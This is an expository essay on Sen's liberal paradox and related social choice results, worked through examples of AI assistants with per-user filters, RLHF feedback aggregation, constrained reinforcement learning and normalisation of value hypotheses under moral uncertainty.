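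Sen's story has only one copy of the book, but an assistant can show the same answer to two people. Adding that option doesn't remove the conflict. In this table, A's score comes first. A's least preferred outcome is the one where both people see the answer.

| | B doesn't see it | B sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't see it | (10, 0) | (0, 5) |
| A sees it | (5, 10) | (−5, 15) |

A does five points better by not looking, whatever B does, and B does five points better by looking, whatever A does. So if the assistant lets each of them set their own filter, they end up at (0, 5), although both would prefer (5, 10). Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person makes the better choice for themselves but both end up with a result they like less than another they could have had.

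### Which condition should give way

Sen blamed the unanimity condition for the conflict. He granted that there is something central in the idea that a community can't reject what all its members prefer, but he concluded that the conflict shows "the unacceptability of the Pareto principle as a universal rule" (reported in Chang 2000, *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*).

One of Sen's arguments compares two cases in which a poor person gains at a rich person's expense. In one, an egalitarian government moves money from the rich person to the poor one. In the other, the government lets the poor person torture the rich one, and the poor person enjoys it. If both people's scores are the same in the two cases, anyone who judges by scores alone must call the cases equally good, which Sen thought absurd. The assistant's table omits the same kind of information. It records that B gets 10 points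 when A sees the answer, but not that B gets them from A reading something A wanted to avoid.

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell draw the opposite lesson from such conflicts. According to Chang, they argue that anyone who gives weight to fairness, apart from its effect on people's utilities, must sometimes favour rules that leave everybody worse off. They apply this argument to liberal rights, which they count as notions of fairness. In the assistant's case, they could fairly ask whom the two rights protect, since keeping them leaves A and B each five points worse off.

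Whether B's right should yield to the unanimous preference depends partly on why A would rather see the answer than let B see it. Geist points out that Prude may not be nosy, and may worry about how Lewd will behave after reading the book. If A fears that B will act on dangerous instructions, A has a serious reason for the preference, but then it was probably a mistake to treat what B sees as B's private affair, and B should lose the protected choice. If A merely dislikes the thought of B enjoying the answer, B's claim to decide is much stronger, and the unanimous preference for "A sees it" carries less moral weight because it rests partly on that dislike.

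Chang thinks both sides rely on questionable assumptions and would keep the unanimity condition by letting people give up their rights. Changing the definition of freedom is less promising. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* examines the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account, on which a person is free if nobody has arbitrary power over them. This account is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberalism and leads to a version of the same paradox.

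### Mishra's example from human feedback

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback. He imagines two annotators, A and B, who rank three outputs about a political party: (1) it is fascist, (2) it is not fascist, and (3) its agenda is too complicated for either label. A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that liberal values require output 3 to rank above output 1, and output 2 above output 3. He concludes that adding the Pareto condition leads to an inconsistency.

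With these rankings, individual rights don't conflict with unanimous preferences. The only preference A and B share is for output 3 over output 1, which agrees with the first of the two rights. The order 2, 3, 1 respects both rights and the shared preference, and output 2 is efficient because B likes it best. In Mishra's text, B should decide both pairs, although the theorem requires two different people to have rights. Letting A decide the first pair wouldn't change this result, since A and B agree on it.

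Changing B's ranking to 1, 2, 3 restores Sen's cycle. A's right puts 3 above 1, B's right puts 2 above 3, and both now prefer 1 to 2. The error is therefore only in the example and doesn't affect the theorem. However, the corrected ranking doesn't fit Mishra's story, because it makes B most want the system to say that the party is fascist, when B feels strongly that it isn't.

The example also stretches the idea of a private matter. Sen's proof works for any pairs of options over which people are decisive, including pairs that concern public matters. But the moral case for letting one person decide depends on the matter being their own, and what a widely used chatbot tells everyone about a political party is hardly a private matter for one annotator. Mishra has a better example in a student who doesn't want to encounter language they consider racist when using a classroom assistant, because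 that preference concerns what the student personally sees.

### Whether universal alignment is impossible

Mishra concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible" and that any system trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen's theorem shows only that every rule fails for some set of preferences. Whether a system's actual users have such preferences is an empirical question.

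In the three-option version of the assistant example, A and B can each rank the options in six ways without ties, which gives 36 combinations. Only two of these cause a conflict, which occurs when A's right, B's right and a unanimous preference form a cycle. In the first, A's ranking is nobody > A > B and B's is A > B > nobody. In the second, A's ranking is B > A > nobody and B's is nobody > B > A.

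Unanimity is harder to reach with more people. Suppose eight others use the assistant, have no rights over these three options, and are each as likely to prefer that A sees the answer as that B does. If everyone's rankings were random and independent, the chance of a cycle would fall from 1 in 18 to 1 in 4,608. Real preferences aren't random, so these figures only illustrate how much the chance of a cycle depends on who the users are. The figures also assume that none of the eight is indifferent between A and B seeing the answer. If all eight are indifferent, the weak form of the Pareto condition no longer applies, but the strong form does, and the conflict between A and B returns.

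According to Parikh, rights and efficiency do not conflict when each person's welfare depends only on what happens in their own domain. If A cares only about A's screen and B only about B's, and an assistant gives each of them what they want on their own screen, no other outcome would make either of them better off. He also shows how easily this condition fails. A man's sleeping position affects his wife if he snores on his back, and a nurse has reason to care about the position an injured patient lies in.

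*Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, calls meddlesome preferences ubiquitous, especially in content moderation. Its examples include not wanting other people to see bomb-making instructions and not wanting AI systems to deceive users. But a meddlesome preference doesn't create a conflict by itself. Suppose A's first choice is that nobody sees the answer, the second is that B sees it, and the last is that A sees it. A still prefers that B not see it, but A and B no longer agree that "A sees it" is better than "B sees it". Showing the answer to B would then respect both rights and be Pareto efficient.

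*Mission Impossible*, a 2026 paper, claims that, except in degenerate cases, no single policy can satisfy all groups when they hold coherent but conflicting moral judgments about the same action in the same context. This claim doesn't depend on anyone having a protected choice. A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by giving different users different answers, though this won't satisfy people who care about what others see.

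Mishra recommends building systems for specific groups of users instead of for everyone. Sen's theorem supports this only if the narrower group is less likely to have the preferences that cause the conflict. Two people are enough for a conflict, so one can arise in a family's assistant, while a system with a million users can avoid it if each user cares only about their own screen. Mishra is right that training on pooled feedback can override private preferences, but a simpler explanation than Sen's theorem is that pooling gives nobody a protected choice.

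### Rights that conflict with each other

Dropping the unanimity condition would stop Sen's cycle, but the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974) that rights can conflict even without any Pareto condition. Sen's third condition gives each of two people a say over a single pair of options, whereas Gibbard's problem arises when each person's say over a private matter holds whatever the other person has chosen.

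Suppose two people each choose white or blue for their own walls. The first wants both people's walls to be the same color, and the second wants them to be different colors.

| First person's walls | Second person's walls | Whose right rules this out | What that person prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | white | the second's | blue for their own walls |
| white | blue | the first's | blue for their own walls |
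| blue | blue | the second's | white for their own walls |
| blue | white | the first's | white for their own walls |

Each preferred change leads to the next row, and the last change leads back to the first row, so the two rights rule out all four options. If matching walls score (10, 0) and differing walls score (0, 10), all four options are Pareto-efficient, so the unanimity condition excludes none of them.

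The conflict over wall colours disappears if each person prefers one colour for their own walls whatever the other does. This condition doesn't help A and B, who already meet it. In the table with four options, A prefers not to see the answer whatever B does, and B prefers to see it whatever A does. Respecting both rights therefore leads to a single result, but A and B both prefer another one.

Gibbard's conflict also depends on treating a right as power over the ranking of complete outcomes. Geist illustrates the difficulty using a variant from a 1992 paper by Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura. Each outcome is written with the first person's colour first. The first person ranks the outcomes white–white, blue–blue, blue–white, white–blue. The second ranks them blue–white, white–blue, white–white, blue–blue. Neither knows what the other will pick, and both want to avoid their worst outcome,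 so the first picks blue and the second picks white.

Both people freely chose their own colour, but the result violates the first person's right as Sen defines it, because that person is decisive between white–white and blue–white and prefers white–white. It seems odd to say that someone's own free choice violated their rights. The economist Kotaro Suzumura recounts that several authors have responded with game-theoretic definitions of rights, which start from what each person may do. Under such a definition, an assistant can respect both people's rights by letting each set their own colour, whatever combination results.

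## Ways to protect rights and what each gives up

A designer who wants protected choices has to weaken at least one condition of Sen's theorem. In the shared-assistant example, with A's score first, the outcomes are worth (10, 0) if nobody sees the unfiltered answer, (5, 10) if only A sees it, (0, 5) if only B does and (−5, 15) if both do. When each person controls their own screen, only B sees the answer (0, 5), though both would prefer that only A see it (5, 10). Some proposals keep the rights and leave this loss in place. Others are meant to recover it, but they need a way to handle people who want their rights back.

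### Rights as constraints

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights don't belong in the combined ranking. In the passage Chang quotes, people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights as they choose. A combined ranking may then guide any choice that is left. The unanimity condition applies only to the options that remain.

An assistant can follow Nozick by discarding every outcome that violates someone's filter setting, then choosing the one with the highest total score from the rest. A's setting rules out outcomes in which A sees the answer, and B's rules out those in which B doesn't, so only "B sees it" is left. If the assistant can also choose when to show B the answer, showing it immediately scores (0, 5) for A and B, and waiting until A has left the room scores (2, 5), so it waits. No permitted outcome dominates (2, 5), but the discarded outcome (5, 10)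 does, so the choice is still Pareto-inefficient.

The size of the loss makes no difference to this procedure. If A scored 1,000 when nobody saw the answer, and A scored 995 and B scored 1,000 when only A saw it, the two settings would still lead to (0, 5). Anyone who accepts rights as absolute constraints has to accept that result.

The discarding step can also leave the assistant with no options if it removes every option that a right-holder ranks below another one differing only in that person's own affairs. This happens in Gibbard's example, where one person wants their walls to match and the other wants them to differ. If the assistant instead asks each person to pick a colour for their own wall and discards every combination inconsistent with those choices, exactly one remains. Nozick's version works because people exercise their rights by choosing, so the assistant doesn't have to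 work out the result from their rankings.

### Rights as control over one's own actions

Peter Gärdenfors, Robert Sugden and, in joint work, Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura defined this idea formally, replacing Sen's condition of minimal liberalism. They describe a right with a game form, which lists each person's available actions and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences. In the assistant's game form, A and B can each turn their own filter on or off, and the four combinations lead to the four outcomes above. The assistant applies the settings they choose without optimising anything.

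*Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) compares Sen's condition for individual rights with a weaker one. Sen's condition forbids choosing y whenever x is available and the right-holder prefers x. The weaker condition forbids this only when x and y are the sole options. It fits the ordinary idea of a right to choose one's own shirt, at least if the person knows what everyone else will wear. Deriving Sen's condition from the weaker one requires a further assumption, that an option rejected in favour of x when they are the only two options must also be rejected from any larger set containing x. This is a sensible requirement for a single planner, but people making separate choices have no reason to satisfy it collectively.

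They also show that identical preferences can lead to different outcomes without violating anyone's rights. Their version of the earlier example uses shirts, and neither person knows what colour the other will pick. If both guard against their worst outcome, both wear white, but if both try for their best, one wears white and the other blue. A rule that maps preferences directly to an outcome can't reproduce this. So even an assistant with perfect value models of A and B wouldn't give them this kind of right by predicting their settings and applying them, because having the right means being able to act.

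Some rights depend on motives, which a game form leaves out. Pattanaik and Xu point out that freedom of religion forbids an employer to dismiss a worker for being Muslim, but not to dismiss a Muslim worker for other reasons. Both dismissals are the same action, so a list of permitted actions can't distinguish them. Similarly, an assistant may give A a short answer because the question is simple, but it shouldn't give A worse answers to push A into switching the filter off. A developer could check for this by asking questions unrelated to the filter and comparing the answers with it on and off.

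Someone also has to decide who gets which right. Sen's main reply to the game-form approach was that the rationale for permitting some actions and forbidding others matters more than the form. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2006), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, illustrate the problem with a smoker and a non-smoker in a train compartment. The smoker most wants to smoke alone, then to smoke in company, and least wants not to smoke. The non-smoker most wants clean air, then to leave, and least wants to stay in the smoke. If the train company gives the smoker the right to smoke, the non-smoker leaves. If smoking requires the non-smoker's permission, nobody smokes and both stay. Both outcomes are efficient, so the company can't use the Pareto condition to decide which right to grant.

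The same question arises for an assistant with a loudspeaker when one person wants answers read aloud and the other wants quiet. Suzumura and Yoshihara propose a first stage in which people judge each outcome together with the procedure that produces it, so someone can prefer a slightly worse outcome reached by a better procedure. They identify conditions under which this stage can select liberal rules that work whatever preferences people later have.

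Giving A and B control over their own actions doesn't by itself remove the prisoner's dilemma between them, and Suzumura and Yoshihara note that the game-form definitions aren't presented as resolving Sen's conflict. Yoshihara (2005) is more hopeful, reporting in a survey that some game forms satisfy plausible liberal criteria and also have efficient Nash equilibria, which are combinations of actions where nobody can gain by changing only their own action.

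The assistant would need to offer one more action, such as a "swap" button. If both people press it, the assistant shows the answer only to A. If only one presses it, the assistant applies that person's usual filter setting, which is on for A and off for B. When both press, A gets 5 and B gets 10. A would drop to 0 by keeping the filter on and to −5 by turning it off, while B would drop to 5 or 0, so neither gains by changing their choice alone. Each person keeps control of their own screen unless they press the button. But it is also an equilibrium for neither to press it, which gives A 0 and B 5. The swap also works only if the assistant holds both people to it.

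### Waiving a right by agreement

The swap button is a small version of Gibbard's solution. Gibbard wrote that "a person's rights are his to use or bargain away as he sees fit" (quoted in McQuillin and Sugden, 2009, *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*). His solution keeps the unanimity condition but weakens minimal liberalism, because a right no longer determines the outcome when all the rights holders prefer to waive their rights.

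The assistant starts from (0, 5), the result of respecting both rights, and looks for an outcome both parties would prefer. It proposes showing the answer only to A, which would give each party five more points. If either declines, the assistant goes back to (0, 5).

When lotteries are possible, there are many such deals. The assistant could show the answer only to A with probability p and otherwise show it to nobody, which gives expected scores of (10 − 5p, 10p). Both people do at least as well as under (0, 5) if p is at least ½. A would prefer p just above ½, for almost 7.5 points, and B would prefer p = 1. With (0, 5) as the disagreement point, the Nash product is (10 − 5p)(10p − 5), which is largest at p = 1, so maximizing it gives the plain swap. Even rights that people waive affect the bargain, because they determine what happens if there is no deal.

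Defenders of this approach say it is more liberal than Sen's. Chang cites the political theorist Russell Hardin, who counts the right to make contracts among the most important liberal rights. Sen objected that whenever personal rights conflict with the Pareto principle, Gibbard's system gives up the rights. Chang replies that a person's concern about others outranks only that same person's private preferences, and only because the person ranks them that way.

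Enforcement is harder to dismiss. Sen pointed out that Lewd can't make sure Prude reads the book once she has it. Similarly, an assistant can put the answer on A's screen but can't make A read it. A and B can each gain 5 points by cheating, and the other then loses 10. If A looks away, A gets 10 instead of 5 and B gets 0 instead of 10. If B finds the answer elsewhere, B gets 15 instead of 10 and A gets −5 instead of 5.

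Chang treats this as a practical obstacle that doesn't affect whether the trade would be good, and Sen conceded this. The obstacle matters more for a system that has to act, because only an available option can dominate another. If no procedure can reliably produce (5, 10), then (5, 10) doesn't make (0, 5) inefficient.

Enforcement can also be unattractive even when it works. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on Crooked Timber, a blog written mostly by academics, objects that a state enforcing the deal would have to penalise Lewd for picking up the book a week later, and imprison him if he refused to pay. An assistant would do something similar but milder if it refused B's later request for an answer to read on B's own screen.

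A designer therefore has to decide whether people can take their waivers back. McQuillin and Sugden give the example of a mine owner who will hire a worker only if he attends her church. Under one set of rules, the employment contract can include church attendance, and the worker then needs the owner's consent to stop going. Under another, he can take the job and still decide each week whether to go. The two sets of rules differ in what the worker can do alone after signing, but a list of what he and the owner can bring about from the starting position, separately or together, would not show that difference.

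If B can revoke the waiver, B will ask for the answer as soon as A has read it. A can foresee this and refuse, which brings back (0, 5). Binding waivers make (5, 10) possible, but they would also let an employer who supplies the assistant require staff to give up their filters. The case for letting two friends trade over a single answer is much stronger than the case for letting employers impose this requirement. In *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, Basu (2007) discusses the principle that governments shouldn't stop voluntary contracts that harm nobody else. He calls it ill-defined, partly because applying it requires an account of what "voluntary" means.

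Sen also doubted that the two people would want the contract. Someone might prefer the swapped outcome and still refuse to trade, because "people attach some importance to minding their own business". Chang answers that the refusal shows the two people don't both prefer the swap, all things considered, so refusing doesn't violate a unanimous preference. Sen could keep the conflict only by defining preference by happiness or desire instead of choice.

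This disagreement affects what data a system should collect. A and B might rate the outcomes exactly as in the table, but A might still refuse the swap when the assistant offers it. A system that learned only from the ratings would assume A's consent. If A understood the offer, the refusal seems a better guide than the ratings, so the assistant should ask for a waiver and never infer one.

### Filtering meddlesome preferences

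A designer could instead ignore preferences that threaten people's rights. The philosopher Robert Goodin proposed "input filters", which exclude certain kinds of preference before an aggregation rule combines the rest. The unanimity condition then holds only for the preferences that pass the filter.

The assistant's scores are easy to split up. Let a be 1 if A sees the answer and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for B. Then

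A's score = 10 − 5a − 10b

B's score = 5b + 10a.

Each person cares twice as much about the other's screen as about their own. If the system drops the terms for the other's screen, −10b and 10a, A's score becomes 10 − 5a and B's becomes 5b. The equal-weight sum is 15 if only B sees the answer, 10 if nobody or both do, and 5 if only A does. On the filtered scores, no other outcome is better for either person than "only B sees it". On the full scores, that outcome is still (0, 5), which is dominated.

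Giving meddlesome preferences a lower weight k, instead of no weight, also works here if k is below ½. "Only B" then totals 15 − 10k, which is more than "only A" at 5 + 10k or the other two outcomes at 10. But a fixed weight fails when enough people object. If n people dislike B seeing the answer as much as A does, their objections total 10kn, while B's own gain is 5. At k = 0.01, more than 50 objectors would overrule B.

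Chang makes the same argument about a majority that wants to persecute a minority. The philosopher R. M. Hare had defended utilitarianism by saying that no real prejudice is intense enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang, like Harsanyi, replies that less intense prejudice can still outweigh it if enough people are prejudiced. He concludes that a liberal theory has to exclude such preferences entirely.

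Philosophers disagree about which preferences to exclude. Harsanyi left out sadism, envy, resentment and malice, arguing that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help them hurt another. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would exclude all "external" preferences, which are preferences about what other people get, even kind ones. He argued that counting these preferences makes a person's chances depend partly on how much others respect or like them.

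A narrow filter can protect one person but not the other. Suppose the assistant excludes B's enjoyment of A's discomfort because it is malicious, but counts A's objection to B reading the answer because it is a moral opinion. The totals are then 10 for showing the answer to nobody, 5 for only A, 5 for only B and 0 for both. The assistant therefore shows it to nobody, which overrules B.

Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring them undercounts the people who hold them, and Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it should prove. Chang prefers the argument that a theory based on equal concern for everyone gives a reason to reject preferences that deny such concern to some people.

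But Chang thinks Dworkin goes too far in also excluding choices about one's own life that come from moral beliefs. Under Dworkin's view, the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling would not count, so a planner would have a reason to make them recycle less. In the assistant example, Chang's version keeps A's moral objection to reading the answer and excludes only A's objection to B reading it.

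To detect meddlesome preferences, a system could ask A to compare outcomes that differ only in what B sees. To exclude them, a developer could fit A's reward model using only comparisons in which B's screen stays the same. Meddlesome preferences are harder to identify in ordinary training data, because an annotator who rates a response to someone else's prompt may be judging it by what they would like to read or by what they think the other person ought to read.

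Even a clean comparison can leave the motive unclear, because different motives can produce the same answer. In Dworkin's example, a white applicant favours a segregated law school. He may want to improve his own chances of admission, which is a personal preference, or he may despise black people, which is an external one.

Filtering out everything people want for others would be a serious loss. The examples of nosy preferences in the textbook chapter *Aggregation* include wanting other people's personal data kept private and wanting others to be treated fairly. A filter that excludes all nosy preferences removes these along with spite. The developer can restore some of them as limits that apply to everybody, but must judge which ones without help from the filter.

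Saari and Petron (2019) suggest restricting the rights instead. In one solution, a person is decisive only if the choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities" on others. They interpret Sen's cycles as signs that some people's choices create difficulties for others. If "strong" means that others lose more than the chooser gains, both rights disappear in our example. B gains 5 by seeing the answer while A loses 10, and A gains 5 by not looking while B loses 10. The assistant could then show the answer only to A. On this reading, however, people can cancel someone's right by disapproving strongly enough, which is what the right should prevent. A workable version would have to distinguish disapproval from other kinds of harm.

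Dworkin defends rights because votes mix personal and external preferences, which are hard to separate. Rights therefore protect people from decisions that external preferences have probably determined. Pooled human feedback mixes the two in much the same way, so a developer who can't reliably filter out external preferences still has a reason to add constraints.

### Limiting the unanimity condition

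Sen himself proposed keeping the rights and limiting the unanimity condition. According to Chang, he would limit it particularly when a unanimous preference rests on illiberal wishes.

An assistant could apply this by respecting every unanimous preference unless it conflicts with protected choices and depends on meddling. A and B both prefer "only A sees it" to "only B sees it". If each considered only their own screen, both would favour "only B", A by 10 to 5 and B by 5 to 0. Their agreement therefore depends entirely on meddling, and the assistant sets it aside. Under the two rights, "only B" then ranks above "nobody", which ranks above "only A", so the result is again (0, 5).

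The result is the same as with a filter, but meddlesome preferences still count when no protected choice is at stake. If A and B use the assistant to choose a charity for a joint donation, what they want for strangers still matters. However, the assistant has to judge why people agree, and it could make a bad mistake by setting aside an agreement based on safety. If A and B disagree about how dangerous the answer is, the assistant also has to resolve that factual dispute.

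Chang argues that a theory of fairness can do the opposite and give the Pareto principle priority, using other principles only when people's preferences conflict. The result depends on how a system implements this. Among the three outcomes in which at most one person sees the answer, "only B" is dominated, so an assistant that discards dominated options first would remove it. Applying A's right, it would then choose "nobody" over "only A", which gives (10, 0). B would lose the option that B's right was meant to secure and get 0. Gibbard's procedure avoids this because bargaining starts at (0, 5), and B wouldn't agree to less than 5.

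### Constraints and priorities in training

In machine learning, the closest counterpart to Nozick's proposal is constrained reinforcement learning. Each response has a cost as well as a reward, and training looks for the policy π that maximises

expected reward under π, subject to expected cost under π ≤ d.

A developer can protect rights by setting the cost to 1 whenever the assistant overrides someone's protected choice and to 0 otherwise. With the same three outcomes, "nobody" has a total score of 10 and a cost of 1, "only A" has a score of 15 and a cost of 1, and "only B" has a score of 5 and a cost of 0.

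If d is 0.1, the best policy shows the answer only to B 90 per cent of the time and only to A the other 10 per cent, for an expected total of 6. This policy uses the whole allowance because the limit applies to the average and each override adds ten points. Over 10,000 such requests, the assistant would override A about 1,000 times. Lowering d to 0.001 would reduce that to about 10.

A limit on the average number of violations can also let them all fall on a small group of users. Suppose every user makes one request, and only 1 per cent of users have a protected choice that the system would gain by overriding. A limit of 0.01 violations per request then lets the system override every one of those choices. Separate limits for each user would spread the violations more evenly, but each user would still have some chance of losing a protected choice.

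A common way to enforce the limit is to subtract a penalty of λ from the reward for each violation, raising λ when violations exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below. In this example, the assistant always overrides A if λ is below 10 and never does if λ is above 10. A developer who fixes λ in advance is using a weighted sum, so a large enough gain can outweigh the right. At λ = 20, the assistant doesn't override A under the original scores. If B's enjoyment of A seeing the answer rose from 10 to 30, the assistant would override A, because doing so would add 30 points and subtract only 20.

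Setting d to zero rules out violations in theory, because the cost is never negative. In practice, the standard formula produces a policy that gives some probability to every response the starting policy could produce, including violations. A learned cost model also makes mistakes, and training favours the violations it misses, because they earn the reward without the cost. A check outside the language model is safer. Ordinary software can read A's filter setting before displaying anything, though deciding whether an answer counts as unfiltered may still take a learned classifier.

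Lexicographic objectives make the priority stricter. The system compares policies first by their rate of violations and uses reward only to break ties. It therefore picks "only B sees it", then waits until A has left the room, and no amount of reward can make up for a violation. But estimated rates almost never tie, so a policy with a violation rate of 0.100 per cent beats one with 0.101 per cent however much worse its answers are. Developers can treat nearly equal rates as ties, but that tolerance is another small allowance for violations.

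A third design lets each user control what appears on their own screen, except for outputs forbidden to everyone, such as instructions for making weapons. This implements rights as a game form, so A and B still end up at (0, 5) unless the system also offers waivers. The design suits users who care mainly about what they see themselves.

Existing measurements can easily miss whether such a system protects anyone's rights. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* reported gains from separate rewards, which are encouraging for personal settings, but those gains measure agreement with a group's judgments, not how often a system overrides an individual's protected choice.

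Tests of harm thresholds have a similar gap. A harm threshold labels a response the same way whoever reads it, but whether a response violates a right depends on who sees it and what that person has chosen. Showing A an unfiltered answer violates A's right, while withholding the same answer from B violates B's. A test of rights would have to keep the prompt fixed, vary the user's setting, and count how often the system overrides that setting, including when other users' preferences favour doing so.

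## Combining competing hypotheses about values

The conflicts over rights were between people. When the value models are instead hypotheses about what one user wants or which moral theory is correct, overruling one wrongs nobody but may still be a mistake. How serious a mistake depends on how likely the hypothesis is and how much is at stake if it is correct.

### Expected value over hypotheses

The usual proposal treats uncertainty about values like uncertainty about the weather. Let pᵢ be the system's credence in hypothesis i, and let uᵢ(a) be the score that option a gets under that hypothesis. The expected value of a is

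V(a) = p₁u₁(a) + p₂u₂(a) + … + pₙuₙ(a),

and the system picks the option with the highest V. Philosophers call this rule maximising expected choiceworthiness. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe it as the most popular theory of how to act under moral uncertainty.

The formula is a weighted sum, the form Harsanyi's theorem supports, with credences as the weights. Like any such sum, it respects unanimity, and if every credence is above zero, an option that maximizes it is never dominated.

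This guarantee also holds only if the scales stay fixed. A system that rescales its models for each new decision can respect unanimity in each one and still make a series of decisions that is worse, under every hypothesis, than another series it could have made.

Credences measure how likely each hypothesis is, so they can't determine how a unit of value under one hypothesis compares with a unit under another. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, illustrate the difficulty with a choice that would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. Total utilitarianism favours this, since total wellbeing doubles, and average utilitarianism opposes it. If a unit of total wellbeing counts the same as a unit of average wellbeing, then in a world of 8 billion people the gain under total utilitarianism is 16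 billion times the loss under average utilitarianism. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, rejects that exchange rate because it would make average utilitarianism count for almost nothing in most choices, but finds any other rate arbitrary.

### How the scale changes the choice

Suppose a user asks an assistant to give away a charitable budget. Under H1 the user cares mostly about people, and under H2 mostly about animals. The assistant has a credence of ½ in each. Option x funds a clinic, y fights a disease that people and animals share, and z funds an animal sanctuary.

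| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| H2 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

With the raw scores, the expected values are 50 for x, 33.5 for y and 5 for z, so the assistant picks x. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling each moral theory's scores to the same range in every decision. If the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, the scores for x, y and z are 1, 0.6 and 0 under H1 and 0, 0.7 and 1 under H2. The expected values become 0.5, 0.65 and 0.5, so the assistant picks y.

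Now add an option w that would harm many patients and do nothing for animals, with scores of −900 under H1 and 0 under H2. All the other options dominate it, so no sensible rule would pick it. But it widens H1's range from 100 points to 1,000, so the scores of x, y and z under H1 become 1, 0.96 and 0.9. These are now so close that the scores under H2 determine the choice. The expected values are 0.5, 0.83 and 0.95, and the assistant picks z.

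All three choices are Pareto-efficient, even if the assistant can use lotteries. A lottery over x and z that scores 60 under H1 must give x a probability of 0.6, so it scores only 4 under H2, compared with 7 for y. Efficiency therefore rules out w but doesn't determine which scale to use.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the scales using only the efficient options. This removes w from the calculation, so the assistant picks y again. It wouldn't help if w scored 11 under H2 instead of 0, because w would then be efficient. H1's range would again be 1,000 points, and the assistant would pick z.

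### Variance normalisation

Range scaling uses only the best and worst options. Sen doubted that it was especially fair, since other scales treat people just as symmetrically. Variance normalisation uses every option, dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean) so that all the models have the same variance.

With x, y and z, the standard deviations are about 41.1 for H1 and 4.19 for H2. Adding w raises them to about 414 and 4.38. To compare the methods, let k be the number of H2 points that count the same as one H1 point. With equal credence in H1 and H2, x ranks highest if k is above 0.175, z ranks highest if k is below 0.05, and y ranks highest in between.

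| Scale | k | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1 | x |
| Equal range | 0.1 | y |
| Equal variance | 0.102 | y |
| Equal range, with w added | 0.01 | z |
| Equal variance, with w added | 0.011 | z |

Variance normalisation is therefore no better than range scaling at ignoring w. Its defenders argue instead from the principle that every theory should have an equal say, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord state formally in two ways. With reasonable further assumptions, the first can lead to variance normalisation, range normalisation or a method based on distances from the median, and the second to variance normalisation or a method based on average differences between pairs of options. Cotton-Barratt et al. tentatively prefer variance normalisation because it is the only method that appears on both lists. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord devote a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) to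 the argument.

Ecoffet and Lehman derive variance normalisation in another way, from a voting scheme. Each theory has the same budget, and a vote of size v uses v² of it. A theory's vote on each option must be proportional to the difference between that option's score and the theory's average score. If the votes use the whole budget, each vote equals that difference divided by the standard deviation of the theory's scores.

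It is less clear why hypotheses should have an equal say than why people should, since each person has a claim to be considered. If one hypothesis implies that a decision barely matters and another implies that it matters enormously, giving them equal influence ignores information about the stakes. Defenders of equal influence can reply that nobody has that information without a common scale, and that equal treatment is then the least arbitrary assumption available.

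The answer also depends on which options are used to calculate the variance. Narrow versions use only the options in the present decision. With just two options, each hypothesis gets a vote weighted only by its credence, however much the options' scores differ. Three hypotheses with equal credence and rankings ABC, BCA and CAB then produce a majority cycle. The system would pay a small fee each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. It would end up with A again after paying three fees, which is worse under every hypothesis than keeping A.

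Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that every narrow method of this statistical kind can produce cycles, and they prefer broad versions. Broad versions set each theory's scale once, using its average variance over all the sets of options the system might face, so the scales don't change when w becomes available. But the developer must say in advance how likely each set of options is, and two developers with different expectations could build systems that make different choices from the same scores.

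*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post by a collaborator of theirs, is more pessimistic. It reports that their joint search found no clearly best way to normalise each model separately, and that no rule of this kind can satisfy the Pareto condition, avoid a dictator and ignore irrelevant alternatives all at once.

Developers can also ask people for the exchange rate. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that experts could give scores on a common scale, or say what an agent should do under moral uncertainty so that developers can infer a scale. In the charity example, the assistant could ask its user how likely H1 would have to be for funding the clinic to be as good a choice as funding the sanctuary. If the answer is 10 per cent, then 0.1 × 100k = 0.9 × 10, so k is 0.9 and the assistant should pick x at equal credence. If the answer is 50 per cent, k is 0.1 and it should pick y. People may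 find it hard to answer such questions consistently, but the exchange rate would at least come from the user rather than from the available options.

### Acting on the most probable hypothesis

A system can avoid needing a common scale by acting on the hypothesis with the highest credence, a rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Its best-known weakness is that it ignores stakes. In one of Gustafsson's examples, the first option scores 5 under theory 1 and 1 under theory 2, while the second scores 4 under both. With 51 per cent credence in theory 1, the rule picks the first option, which scores one point more than the second if theory 1 is correct but three points less if theory 2 is. Gustafsson notes that this objection assumes the theories share a common scale, which supporters of the rule deny.

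The rule's recommendation also depends on how theories are divided. If a system has 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 60 per cent in a duty-based theory, it follows the duty-based theory. If that theory is then split into two variants, each with 30 per cent credence, the system follows utilitarianism instead, even when both variants recommend the same action. Gustafsson replies that anyone who thinks the variants belong together must have some principle for grouping theories, and can apply the rule to the groups.

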